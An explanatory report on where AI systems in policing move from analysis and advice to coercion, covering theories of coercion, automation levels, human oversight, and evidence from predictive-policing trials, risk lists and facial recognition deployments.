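# Where AI advice ends and AI coercion begins in security and policing

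## What separates advice, analysis and defence from coercion?

Police forces and security teams use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast where burglaries are likely, compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, flag odd logins and cut off computers that an intruder has entered. Some systems also issue fines or lock people out of their accounts, and a robot or drone could use physical force against someone.

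These uses differ in how they affect people. A forecast gives an analyst information, while a fine takes money from a household. In *Should police AI have discretion?*, Fraser Sampson, a former UK Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, asks whether a police system is "a decision-making tool or a decision support tool", and adds that nobody needed to ask this when software could only support decisions. He also distinguishes office work from operational powers. A police force that uses AI to buy vehicles or plan staffing is like any other public body, but when it stops and searches people, it exercises the force of the state.

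The same device can be used for analysis, advice or coercion. A roadside camera that reads number plates can simply count cars. If the police load a list of stolen vehicles, it can flag one as it passes. With further software, it could recommend a police stop, post a fine to the registered keeper, or send a signal that disables the engine. The lens and the plate-reading program may be identical in all five uses, so the technology alone does not determine which are coercive. That depends on what coercion is, which philosophers have debated for half a century.

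### Threats, force and the power to enforce

In the encyclopedia entry *Coercion*, Maximilian Kiener defines coercion as "the use of force or threats to control a person's actions" and distinguishes it from persuasion and manipulation. A road-safety campaign that persuades drivers not to speed is therefore not coercive, however well it works. The dispute is over how force and threats are related.

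The American philosopher Robert Nozick set the terms of the modern debate in a 1969 essay that concentrated on threats. Suppose a city wants to keep a driver out of a bus lane and puts up a sign that threatens a camera fine for anyone who enters. On Nozick's analysis, in the simplified form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives, the city coerces the driver if and only if six conditions hold:

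1. The city aims to keep her from entering the lane.
2. It communicates a claim to her.
3. The claim indicates that, if she enters, the city will bring about a consequence that makes entering less desirable to her than staying out.
4. She finds the claim credible.
5. She stays out.
6. Part of her reason for staying out is to make that consequence less likely.

The last two conditions make coercion depend on what the driver wants and does. The city has not coerced her if she ignores the sign and pays the fine, or if she never wanted to use the lane. An officer who pulls her from the car and handcuffs her does not coerce her either, on this view, because he leaves her nothing to choose. H. J. McCloskey, who followed Nozick, defended this result in 1980, arguing that a coerced person acts, whereas a person under physical force has things happen to her. That boundary may be sensible for a theory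 of choice under pressure, but it excludes the plainest cases of coercion in policing.

Scott Anderson's *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (2010) starts from those plain cases. Anderson calls Nozick's account the "pressure" approach and revives an older one, in which a coercer has or builds a marked advantage in power over someone and uses it to constrain what that person can do. The coercer may grab, shackle or jail the person, or threaten to do so unless the person meets a demand. In both cases, the coercer's decision takes effect even if the person doesn't cooperate. J. R. Lucas, whose 1966 book Anderson draws on, accordingly called imprisonment "the paradigm form of coercion".

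Anderson's main argument against the pressure approach concerns credibility. If Smith threatens to smash Jones's car with a sledgehammer unless Jones hands over $50, whether this puts pressure on Jones depends on facts outside the threat, such as whether Jones can lock the car in a garage, disarm Smith, retaliate or call the police. Pressure theories implicitly assume that Jones can do none of this, so Anderson argues that they rely on the difference in power that his own account describes. Similarly, a letter demanding payment of a fine puts pressure on people because courts and bailiffs can enforce it.

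Anderson argues that a bluff succeeds only because others have carried out similar threats before, so bluffs are not a counterexample even though the bluffer lacks the power he claims. For example, drivers slow down for an empty camera housing beside a road because real cameras have cost them money in fines.

One drawback of the enforcement account is that it counts a law against murder as coercive even if everyone who obeys would have refrained anyway and the rest ignore it, so coercion need not change anyone's behaviour. Another is that it excludes some threats that people experience as coercive, such as a trader's threat not to deal with a customer who could easily go elsewhere. Anderson accepts both results. Neither matters much in policing, where the difference in power is large and people cannot switch to another police force.

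The most useful definition of coercion for police and security work therefore covers both force and threats. An action is coercive if it forces, confines, penalises or dispossesses a person, or compels them by a credible threat of any of these. Examples are stops, arrests, fines, seizures, lockouts and uses of force. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hans Kelsen's older legal theory already counted the confiscation or destruction of property as coercive, along with the detention of suspects. Lockouts are a newer case, but Anderson noted in 2010 that exclusion from banking and credit could severely constrain what a person can do, especially when a few institutions hold that power and act together.

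Lockouts also show why it can be hard to tell a threat from an offer. A bank might freeze a customer's account and then promise to restore it if she sends identity documents. The promise looks like an offer when compared with the frozen account, because it improves her position, but like a threat to keep her money out of reach when compared with a working account. Philosophers call the point of comparison the baseline. David Zimmerman, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, would set the baseline at the customer's position had the bank not interfered with her. On that baseline, the freeze is what coerces her, however politely the bank words its later message.

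None of this shows whether the freeze was wrong. Some philosophers build wrongness into the definition of coercion. Alan Wertheimer holds that a proposal is a threat only if it would leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be. Accounts of this kind have trouble with justified law enforcement, since they tend to class coercion as immoral from the outset. Anderson wants observers to be able to recognise force, and threats of it, before they judge whether either was justified. The lawful arrest of a burglar is then both coercive and justified. Anderson's usage is better for classifying machines, because people can agree that something is a fine even if they disagree about whether it is fair.

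### The authority behind the machine

The power to coerce is concentrated in the state. In *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1919) defined the state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. He added that force is neither the state's normal nor its only means, but that other institutions and individuals may use it only as far as the state permits. Anderson likewise ties state authority to a monopoly on the right to coerce. A shop guard who detains a thief and a company that clamps cars both act with the state's permission.

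Weber also observed that organised rule needs an obedient staff and the material means of administration. Automated enforcement shifts work from the staff to the equipment, which makes it unclear who coerces when no official takes part. Nozick and Anderson both treat coercion as the intentional act of an agent, and a plate-reading program is probably not such an agent. Anderson argues that an official who keeps to her role does not herself coerce, although the state may coerce through her office. His reasoning suggests that a fine issued by a program is the act of the authority that runs the program, just as if a clerk had signed it, and that it is equally a penalty in both cases.

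### Four roles for one camera

The machine's role is separate from the question of whether the authority coerces. In an *analytic role*, a system sorts, matches or scores information without recommending an act. Examples are the camera that counts cars and the camera that matches a plate with the stolen list. In an *advisory role*, a system recommends or warns, and a person decides what to do, as when the camera's software suggests that a patrol stop the car. In a *defensive role*, a system blocks or contains a threat to what it protects. A camera at the gate of a police depot, for example, might keep the barrier down for unknown plates. In a *coercive role*, the system itself imposes the force, penalty or loss. The posted fine penalises the keeper, and the engine signal takes away the use of the car and may strand the driver in it.

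The camera's role depends on how police are told to respond to its output as well as on the output itself. If a police force orders its patrols to stop every flagged car, a match alone functions as a recommendation, and arguably as a command.

Defence is the hardest role to distinguish from coercion. Anderson discusses William Edmundson's example of a weak man who builds up his muscles until the local bully loses interest in him. The man's strength changes the bully's behaviour, but Anderson sees no need to call the bully coerced. Blocking an attack differs in aims and techniques from broadly disabling the attacker or threatening to do so. Anderson concedes that defence can gradually become offence during a fight.

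On this test the depot barrier is defensive, since it keeps a car out and leaves the driver free to go anywhere else. Cutting the engine of a car that is heading for a crowd is coercive because it disables the driver, even though it may be entirely justified. A barrier is also coercive if it shuts a resident out of the street where she lives, because it deprives her of something she was entitled to use.

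### Six steps from the lens to the driver

A police or security action breaks down into six steps. Suppose the passing car is on the stolen list:

- **Sense:** the camera photographs the plate.
- **Analyse:** software reads the characters and finds them on the list.
- **Recommend:** it proposes a stop.
- **Decide:** a person or a program settles whether the stop will happen.
- **Carry out:** a patrol pulls the car over.
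- **Review:** a supervisor or a court checks whether the stop was right, and someone corrects the list if it was wrong.

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, draw similar lines for software that acts on its own outputs. They distinguish prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and want an auditable record from the source data through the action and its effect to the feedback that follows.

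A system is analytic if it only analyses, and advisory if it also recommends. It stops being advisory when it takes over the decision, even if people carry that decision out. For example, a dispatch program has made the decision if it sends a patrol to stop a car and no officer is free to decline. The driver is coerced when the patrol pulls her over. With a fine, coercion begins with the notice, whether or not she has paid, because the notice is already a demand backed by enforcement.

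Moving from a recommendation to a decision should involve discretion, even though it may take only one click. Sampson cites Lord Scarman, who reported to the UK parliament on the Brixton disorders of 1981 and described a police officer's discretion as "the art of suiting action to circumstance". If a car is flagged as stolen, for example, a patrol officer may know that the owner recovered it that morning and that nobody has updated the list. An officer who is really making the decision can use that knowledge and let the car go.

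### Ten levels of automation

Engineers have a finer scale for the shift from advice to independent action. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. These levels have since become a standard reference for automation of every kind. The right-hand column below applies them to a camera that has recorded a possible traffic offence.

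| Level | What the machine does | The camera and the fine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | A clerk studies the footage and does everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The screen lists no action, a warning letter, a fine or a court summons |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows a warning letter or a fine |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen proposes a fine |
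| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if a person approves | The fine goes out when the clerk clicks "approve" |
| 6 | Gives a person limited time to veto, then acts | The fine goes out after ten minutes unless the clerk cancels it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs a person | The fine goes out and the clerk receives a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs a person only on request | The clerk learns of the fine only by looking it up |
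| 9 | Acts, and informs a person only if the program selects the case for this | The clerk sees only the fines that the software picks out |
| 10 | Chooses and acts without any human part | The fine goes out and no clerk ever sees it |

A single level of automation describes a system poorly, because the system may be almost fully automatic at one stage and manual at the next. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Each function has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. The first two correspond to sensing and analysing. Selection covers both recommending and deciding, so the ten-level scale is still useful within it. Implementation corresponds to carrying out the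 action, and none of the four functions covers review.

The stolen-car camera therefore gets a separate rating for each stage rather than a single score. It photographs and checks every plate with no human help, so acquisition and analysis rate near the top of the scale. Selection is at level 4 if the software proposes a stop and an officer decides. Implementation is manual because two officers in a car make the stop. The label "highly automated" therefore fits only acquisition and analysis, while a police force that calls the system "human-led" is right only about selection and implementation.

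### In the loop and on the loop

The boundary between levels 5 and 6 in the table matters more than any other for human control. At level 5 a person must approve each act, which engineers call having a human *in the loop*. At level 6 a person watches and can intervene, which is usually called having a human *on the loop*. If the clerk is away from her desk, fines wait for her approval at level 5 but go out without it at level 6. At level 7 she still has some oversight, but she can only try to undo what has already happened. From level 8 upwards she may not know that there is anything to undo, and the system is fully autonomous because it acts without a person deciding on the particular case.

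The College of Policing's *Considerations for deciding when and where to use artificial intelligence (AI)*, which advises UK forces, describes the human in the loop as the person who makes the final decision, with advice from the AI and an awareness of the system's risks and limits. A clerk who approves every proposal without reading it would not fit this description, even though the process would formally meet level 5.

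Monitoring an automated system is difficult in an unusual way. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs in which automation leaves operators with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Parasuraman and colleagues (2000) added that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. The clerk who once studied footage now studies the system's proposals, and she may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Courts and legislators have their own tests for who made a decision, and these may not match an engineer's diagram.

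### How heavy, and how automatic

The fine costs the driver the same amount in every row of the table. The severity of an act is separate from how much of the process leading to it runs without a human decision, though people who debate police technology often confuse the two. *Automation* (2003), a design standard from the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines automation as a device or system independently performing a function that a human formerly carried out. The definition does not depend on how serious the function is. A camera that counts cars all night without supervision is fully automatic and harms nobody. An officer who recognises a stolen car from memory and arrests the driver at gunpoint does something severe to the driver without using any automation.

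Anderson roughly measures the weight of an act by how wide a range of a person's activities it prevents and for how long. Killing, grave injury, shackling and close confinement block nearly everything a person might do. Drugging, electric stunning and manhandling have a similar effect for a shorter time. Denying someone the material means of ordinary life, such as food, shelter or tools, ranks lower, and broad legal disabilities rank lower still. A single traffic fine ranks low, though enforcement can escalate if the driver refuses to pay. Disabling a car's engine ranks higher than a fine, and how much higher depends on whether the car is parked or in the fast lane of a motorway.

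How much an AI system does on its own and how seriously its use affects people are separate questions, and confusing them produces bad arguments on both sides. Critics may treat a system's automation as proof of oppression even if the system only counts things. Defenders may call a system advisory because an officer signs off each arrest, which describes the software's role accurately but leaves out what happens to the person arrested. Sensible rules consider both questions. The College of Policing points forces to UK government guidance that gives the use of AI on its own in high-risk, high-impact situations as an example of inappropriate use. Applying that test requires assessing the weight of the consequences as well as the system's autonomy.

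Weight also determines how much the review step can repair. If the camera misreads a plate and a fine goes to the wrong keeper, an appeal can cancel the fine and return the money. But an appeal comes too late to prevent a crash if the same misreading cuts the engine of the wrong car at speed, so a human check is worth far more before the signal is sent than afterwards.

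## How does a crime forecast turn into pressure on people?

Predictive policing means using data to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved in it. A forecast starts as analysis and becomes advice when a supervisor gives it to a patrol. A forecast about a place, such as a marked square on a map, leads officers to a street where they may deal with anyone who happens to be there, while a list of names leads them to the homes of particular people.

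### Burglaries as aftershocks

The best-known place-based system is PredPol, a US product that its makers renamed Geolitica in 2021. Its model comes from the study of earthquakes. A large earthquake makes further tremors more likely for a while, and a burglary has a similar effect on a street, partly because burglars return to places where they have succeeded. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe the version that police tested in Los Angeles and in the English county of Kent. The software divides a police area into boxes of 150 by 150 metres and estimates a rate of crime for each one:

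rate = μ + Σ θω·exp(−ω(t − tᵢ))

μ is the box's background rate, which the software estimates from the past year's crime reports. The sum adds a term for each earlier crime in the box, where t is the present and tᵢ is the time of that crime. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime directly sets off, and ω determines how quickly the effect fades.

Suppose a box has a background rate of 0.1 burglaries a day, θ is 0.3, ω is 0.1, and burglaries happened there 2 and 10 days ago. Each burglary adds θω, or 0.03 a day, to the rate when it happens. This addition shrinks to 0.03 × exp(−0.2), about 0.025, after 2 days and to 0.03 × exp(−1), about 0.011, after 10 days. The rate is therefore about 0.136 a day, 36% above the background. The chance of a burglary in the next 24 hours is still only about one in eight, and most real boxes have far lower rates.

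The software has to infer which burglaries were aftershocks, because crime reports do not record this. It starts with provisional values of μ, θ and ω and divides each crime among its possible origins in proportion to what each contributes to the rate. A burglary in the example box today would count as 74% background, 18% aftershock of the more recent burglary and 8% aftershock of the older one. The software then recalculates μ, θ and ω from these shares and repeats both calculations until the values settle. The model uses no information about individuals or about where police have patrolled.

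In the Los Angeles trial, the software ran early each morning, ranked the boxes and put the top 20 on a map, which commanders printed for officers at roll call. Because the software always picked 20, a box could be on the map even if a crime there was unlikely, as long as it ranked above the boxes left off.

### What the field trials found

Mohler and colleagues tested the maps in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department over 510 days between 2011 and 2013. Each day the algorithm and a crime analyst drew up separate maps, and officers received one of the two at random. The maps looked alike, and the officers did not know there were two kinds. Commanders asked them to use their spare time to "get in the box" and let them choose their tactics.

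The algorithm forecast crime more accurately than the analyst did. In Southwest Division, on days when officers did not have the algorithm's map, 4.7% of the crimes fell inside its boxes, which covered 1.3% of the area. Under the same conditions, 2.1% fell inside the analyst's boxes.

The algorithm's effect on crime is less certain. On algorithm days, every extra 1,000 minutes of patrol in the boxes was associated with about one fewer crime, which the researchers translate into 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week at average patrol levels, a fall of 7.4%. On analyst days the association was about half as large and not statistically significant. This difference in significance does not establish that the two associations differ. The published figures imply a gap between them of about 0.5 crimes per 1,000 minutes, with a standard error of roughly 0.7, which is compatible with no gap.

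The trial also randomised only the maps officers received, not how long they patrolled the boxes. Officers patrolled them in their spare time, and they probably have more of it on quiet days. This could link more patrolling to less crime even if the patrols deterred none. Two of the researchers had co-founded PredPol, and three more sat on its advisory board.

Police in Shreveport, Louisiana, ran a different experiment in 2012. Their model estimated the chance of at least one property crime over the next month in each 400-by-400-foot grid cell. It used the season, past property crime, juvenile arrests and calls about disorder. The maps showed cells with a chance of 40 to 60% in orange and anything higher in red. Three districts sent special patrols to the orange and red cells, while three others sent them to places where crimes had recently clustered.

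Priscillia Hunt, Jessica Saunders and John Hollywood, who evaluated the experiment in 2014 for RAND, a US research institute, found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the forecast districts. Six districts are too few to detect anything but a large effect. The police also never held the monthly meetings meant to set a common strategy, and the hours they put in each month fell by more than 60% during the trial. Two of the forecast districts recorded 35% less property crime than their controls in the first four months, when effort was high, but the difference did not last.

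In Philadelphia the question was what officers should do with a forecast once they have it. Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, used HunchLab, a program that combines crime history with census and map data. They randomly assigned 20 police districts to four conditions:

- Officers heard about the forecast areas at roll call.
- They heard about them, and a marked car patrolled only those areas.
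- They heard about them, and plain-clothes officers in an unmarked car did the same.
- Policing went on as usual, without access to the forecasts.

With marked cars, the expected number of property crimes in the forecast areas was 31% lower than under ordinary policing, but the p-value was 0.208, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The other two approaches had little effect on property crime, and none of the three clearly reduced violence. CrimeSolutions' *Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment*, a US Justice Department rating, concludes that on balance the experiment did not have its intended effects.

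The main difficulty was that few crimes happened in the forecast areas. In the control districts, these areas covered about 7% of the land and had about 14% of the property crimes, twice the share expected by chance, but that was only 68 crimes in five districts over three months.

The same rarity explains the low success rate that The Markup, a US newsroom that investigates technology, found for Geolitica's forecasts in Plainfield, New Jersey. Its series *Prediction* put the rate at less than 1%. The reporters checked 23,631 forecasts from 2018, all for places that Plainfield's police had not patrolled. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the forecast type, according to beSpacific's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes*.

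The Plainfield figure is the share of forecasts that came true, while the 4.7% from Los Angeles is the share of crimes that fell in a box, so the two can't be compared directly. Southwest Division's 46 successes in Los Angeles came from roughly 4,700 boxes, so about 1% of its forecasts came true. In about 99 boxes out of 100, nobody reported the forecast crime during the shift. The results of the most favourable trial and the harshest press investigation are therefore closer than their headlines suggest. A low hit rate does not show that the software did worse than chance, which would take a comparison with unmarked boxes.

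### From the box to the stop

Coercion begins when an officer stops somebody, not when people merely see a patrol. A visible patrol may deter a thief, which is how Mohler and colleagues believe the method works, but residents can walk past it. In Los Angeles, officers decided whom to stop, and the trial recorded how long they spent in the forecast boxes but not what they did there.

RAND reports that in two of Shreveport's forecast districts, officers drove through the marked cells looking for people who were violating local ordinances or acting suspiciously. They stopped these people and asked what they knew about property crime in the area. If someone had a serious record or an outstanding warrant, officers searched them and arrested them if they could. In the third district, officers concentrated on truancy and drugs.

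The model forecast burglary and theft, but officers stopped people for truancy. The forecast changed where officers looked for reasons to suspect people, though it gave them no reason to suspect anyone in particular. Someone who skipped school a mile away was therefore less likely to meet a patrol. US courts strengthen this effect by letting officers count a high-crime location as one ground for suspicion, though not a sufficient one.

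This attention also tends to stay in the same place. Although the Los Angeles boxes could move every shift, 97% of the algorithm's boxes in Southwest Division were in the same position the next day, and 62% were still there a month later. For the analyst's boxes, the figures were 27% and 3%. Someone who lives on a high-ranking block can therefore expect officers week after week. In Shreveport, staff began adding the locations of recent field interviews to the maps, so those stops could influence where officers patrolled next.

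### The feedback loop

If police find more crime where they look for it, and the software learns from what they find, the forecasts may confirm themselves. Kristian Lum and William Isaac demonstrated this in 2016 with drug records from Oakland, California. Survey-based estimates suggested that drug use was fairly evenly spread across the city, while recorded drug crime clustered in poorer, largely non-white neighbourhoods. They ran PredPol's published algorithm on the records, and it picked out the same neighbourhoods. When they simulated officers finding 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, its forecasts for those places rose further.

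Danielle Ensign and colleagues modelled the loop mathematically in 2018 as an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for recorded crimes in one neighbourhood and blue balls for those in another. Each day the police draw a ball at random, patrol the matching neighbourhood and put the ball back. If they discover a crime there, they add another ball of that colour.

In the urn model, each colour of ball stands for a neighbourhood. If the urn starts with six red balls and four blue ones, and both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the red share stays at 60% on average indefinitely, because the police collect no evidence from the neighbourhood they did not visit. If the red neighbourhood has 10% more crime, a proportionate split would give it about 52% of the patrols, but in the model it eventually gets nearly all of them.

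Defenders of PredPol can reasonably reply to the Oakland study that the Los Angeles trial used burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which victims report whether or not a patrol is near. The Oakland study used drug crime, which police mostly discover themselves. Ensign and colleagues accept that reports from residents weaken the feedback loop, but found that they do not remove it as long as discovered crimes also enter the data. They propose giving a discovered crime less weight the more likely the police were to be there.

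Reported crime data also has gaps. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that the chance of police learning of a crime varies with race, sex and age.

Patrols can also lower a box's rank, because the box will produce fewer reports if officers deter burglars. In Southwest Division, the share of crimes inside the algorithm's boxes fell from 4.7% to 3.9% when officers had the map, although a change that small may be noise. Mohler and colleagues suggest adding patrol times and locations to future models to account for police activity.

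In the Los Angeles trial, total arrests in the divisions fell or stayed level on days when officers used the algorithm's forecasts. Officers made more arrests in the areas the algorithm flagged than in those the analysts flagged, but no more than expected from the higher crime rate there. The racial make-up of those arrested did not differ significantly between days when officers used the algorithm's forecasts and days when they used the analysts'. This is reasonable evidence that the algorithm was no more biased than the analysts, but it cannot show that either was unbiased, because both worked from the same police records.

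In Plainfield, 75% of public housing stood in areas that the software targeted more than the median, according to data from The Markup. Residents get the same extra patrols whether this targeting reflects where thefts happen or where people report them, and nobody can tell how much each contributes without an independent measure of crime.

### From the list to the front door

When a forecast names individuals, a patrol no longer meets them by chance. In 2013 the Chicago Police Department drew up a Strategic Subject List of 426 people whom a model ranked as most at risk of involvement in a homicide, mainly because they had been arrested with people who were later killed. The list was partly meant to protect them, through warnings and offers of help.

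In a 2016 evaluation, Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, the RAND researchers who had studied Shreveport, compared people on the list with others of similar background and criminal history. Those on the list were no less likely to become victims of a homicide or shooting, but police were more likely to arrest them for a shooting. The researchers found that commanders had received little guidance on what to do with the names, and suggested that officers had used the list to look for suspects after a shooting.

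Some of those arrests may have been sound police work, but the model estimated who was in danger, and officers used its output to decide whom to investigate. The arrest was the coercive step, and it followed advice the model had not been designed to give. Chicago stopped using the list in 2019.

Operation LASER, which began in Los Angeles in 2011, used a points system that anyone could work out by hand. A person received five points each for gang membership, being on parole or probation, a previous arrest with a handgun, and violent crime, plus one point for every recent contact with the police. Analysts put high scorers into bulletins as "chronic offenders", and officers sent them letters, knocked on their doors and looked for them on patrol.

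The police department's inspector general reviewed the programme in 2019 and found that 44% of these chronic offenders had at most one arrest for a violent crime, and about half had no arrest involving a gun. Police stations also differed in how they chose people and kept records, and some names had not come from the points system.

Adding a point to a person's score for a police contact created a feedback loop. An officer might stop someone because of his score, find nothing and let him go, and the stop would then raise the score. The bulletin was officially advisory, but in practice officers sought people out because it listed them, and then had to find a lawful ground for the stop. The department suspended the list in 2018 and closed the programme the following year.

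The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, scored residents on their criminal histories, including charges that prosecutors had dropped. Analysts then picked "prolific offenders" from the results, many of them teenagers. The office also kept a separate list of hundreds of school pupils it considered likely to commit crimes, and did not tell parents about it.

The *Tampa Bay Times* reported in 2020 that deputies repeatedly visited listed people and their families, often without a warrant or a particular crime to investigate. When relatives objected, deputies looked for violations of the local property code. They cited Robert Jones, the father of one listed teenager, for tall grass and missing house numbers, and also arrested him.

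A deputy's first visit may have been only a request. A resident who can decline to talk and close the door has lost little. But once a family has learned that refusing brings a fine, every later visit carries a threat, even if the deputy is polite and writes nothing down. In Pasco, coercion therefore began when families had reason to expect a second citation, before they received it.

Jones and three other residents sued in 2021. In a December 2024 settlement, the sheriff's office admitted violating their constitutional rights and agreed to pay $105,000. By then it had ended the visits. The programme gave people no way to contest a score, so a court was the only real means of review.

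### What police forces use in 2025 and 2026

Several of the best-known crime forecasting systems are no longer in use, but their techniques are. The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in 2020, as Kent's police had already done, and Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. Police in the German cities of Karlsruhe and Stuttgart dropped a burglary-forecasting program called PRECOBS because they had too few crimes for reliable forecasts. SoundThinking, a US company which bought HunchLab in 2018, took on Geolitica's engineers and some of its patents, and it sells software that plans patrols.

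The US Border Patrol analyses number-plate camera records for driving patterns it considers suspicious. Local police then stop some of the drivers, often on an unrelated pretext that conceals the agency's role. Here the forecast leads to coercion within hours, and the driver may never learn that a forecast existed.

The Dutch national police forecast crime by area with a program called CAS, and Amsterdam keeps a list of 400 young people whom officials consider at risk of committing serious crimes. Those on the list receive intensive counselling and close police attention, and one mother said the attention had made her feel like a prisoner. European Union law now bans some predictions about individuals but not forecasts about places.

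Britain's position is harder to establish. In *Policing and artificial intelligence*, Muir and O'Connell (2025) cite the National Police Chiefs' Council's statement that every force uses data analytics and at least a third use advanced forms. They also report that there is little public information about how forces use these tools, and only nine of the 43 forces they surveyed replied. The government runs a register of algorithms used by public bodies, but police forces do not have to contribute. Jorgensen and colleagues report that it held two police entries as of 2025.

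*Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales* (Taka, Sevegnani and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest inventory, with 58 AI tools identified from public documents and interviews. A third were in operation and another 38% had been trialled. Forecasts of crime hot spots appeared mainly in the early stages of policing and investigation, while scores for individuals were most typical of prisons and probation.

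Some police forces score individuals too. Avon and Somerset Police has rated known offenders by their likelihood of reoffending. In February 2024, after years of complaints about race and data protection, London's Metropolitan Police scrapped its Gangs Violence Matrix, which rated people red, amber or green. The force still ranks men accused of offences against women and girls by the number, recency and seriousness of the allegations, and detectives pursue the top 100. Unlike in Pasco, detectives start from allegations of specific crimes, and they still need evidence of one before they can arrest anybody.

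In February 2025, Amnesty International UK called for a ban on predictive policing. It found that 32 British forces had used forecasts about places and 11 had used forecasts about individuals. Amnesty argued that the data reflect decades of discriminatory stops and arrests, so the forecasts lead officers back to Black and poor communities, where they stop and search people who have done nothing wrong and sometimes use force on them.

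The National Police Chiefs' Council replied that the public would expect forces to concentrate on areas with the most reported crime, and that visible patrols there deter violence and make people feel safer. Research on hot-spot patrols in general gives this argument some support, but the argument is about patrolling places and does little to justify scoring people. The government has sided with the police on targeting places. In August 2025 it announced funding for an interactive crime map of England and Wales, which it wants running by 2030.

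People who work on racial bias in policing draw a similar distinction. Jorgensen and colleagues brought together 15 police officers and staff, 11 community representatives and four academics to assess 13 uses of AI in mixed groups. All three groups that rated hot-spot mapping called it a medium risk, acceptable in specific contexts with rigorous checks, while all four that rated predictive profiling of individuals called it unacceptable. Participants objected to the premise of judging people by what they might do, so a more accurate model would not resolve their objection. The organisers had recruited mainly through a police programme on race, so the officers who took part may not be typical.

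## When is a match or an alert enough to stop or arrest someone?

Police use crime forecasts to choose places to watch or people to visit, and facial recognition to help identify people. Facial recognition software compares a face with stored photographs and suggests whose it is. Police mainly use two kinds: live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist in real time, and retrospective facial recognition, which searches stored photographs for a face recorded earlier, for example in footage of a burglary.

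Live watchlists and retrospective searches differ in where the suspicion comes from. With a live watchlist, the police usually have a reason to look for someone before the camera is switched on, so they only need the match to show whether a passer-by is that person. In a retrospective search, they start with a crime and no suspect, and they come to suspect someone because of the match.

### From the camera to the stop

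A live facial recognition deployment begins with a watchlist. In Western Australia, it contained police photographs of people with outstanding warrants, suspects in serious offences, people under legal restrictions and missing persons. A camera on or near a marked police vehicle films the street. Software turns each face it finds into a template, a set of numbers that describes the face's features. It then compares this template with every template on the watchlist and scores how similar they are.

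If a score reaches a threshold the police have set, officers receive an alert. They compare the pictures, take account of things like poor lighting, and decide whether to speak to the person. According to the Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, an alert is not by itself grounds to arrest anyone or use police powers.

A similarity score is a position on the software's own scale, but it is easy to misread as the probability that two pictures show the same person. In November 2025 the Home Office, the UK interior ministry, tried live facial recognition at the Welsh port of Holyhead with a threshold of 0.64, as Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition* reports. A score of 0.64 does not mean a 64% chance of a match, and only testing can establish how often pairs above the threshold are wrong. A higher threshold produces fewer false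 alerts but makes the system miss more of the people the police want.

A longer watchlist also produces more false alerts, because each extra photograph is one more that a stranger might resemble. In 2023, the National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm used by London's Metropolitan Police. It found a false alert for about one face in 60,000 with 1,000 people on the watchlist, and about one in 6,000 with 10,000 people.

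Checking an alert can be coercive even when it doesn't lead to an arrest. In February 2024, Metropolitan Police officers stopped Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime volunteer, near London Bridge after a false alert. He showed them identity documents, but they kept him there for at least 20 minutes, asked for his fingerprints and warned that they could arrest him, though they did not.

### Nine true alerts and ten false ones

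Even a system that rarely makes mistakes can be wrong in half of its alerts, because almost nobody in a crowd is on the watchlist. Suppose 100,000 people pass a camera and ten of them are listed. The system detects 90% of listed people and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else. It gives 9 true alerts (10 × 0.9) and about 10 false ones (99,990 × 0.0001). It handles about 99.99% of the faces correctly, but an officer who acts on an alert is slightly more likely to stop the wrong person than the right one.

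The share of alerts that are true is:

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the share of passers-by who are on the list, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alert rate. If 100 of the 100,000 people were listed instead of ten, the same system would give 90 true alerts and still 10 false ones, so 90% of its alerts would be right.

Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, used a similar calculation to argue against the Western Australian trial. It assumed a false-alert rate of 0.1%, which gives 100 false alarms in a crowd of 100,000, IT Brief Australia reports. The arithmetic is right, but the police's own results point to a much lower rate.

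### What the trials recorded

The Western Australian trial ran from June to October 2026. In 100 deployments the cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces and produced 292 alerts, 9 of them wrong. The police report an error rate of 0.00065%, which is the share of all scanned faces that led to a wrong alert. The share of alerts that were wrong is 3.1%, or about one in 32.

Both figures are correct. The first, about 1 in 153,000, is the chance that the van will mistakenly flag a given passer-by. An officer who has just received an alert needs the second, because the officer is deciding about someone the system has already picked out.

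The share of alerts that are false also depends on where the van is parked. At the Perth Royal Show, the cameras scanned 223,749 faces and gave 15 alerts. If the rate of false alerts per face was the same there as in the whole trial, one or two of the 15, or roughly 10%, would have been false.

British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces at busy London railway stations between February and July 2026. The scans produced one alert, which was false, according to records that Liberty Investigates journalists obtained and that Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* describes. The trial cost more than £320,000.

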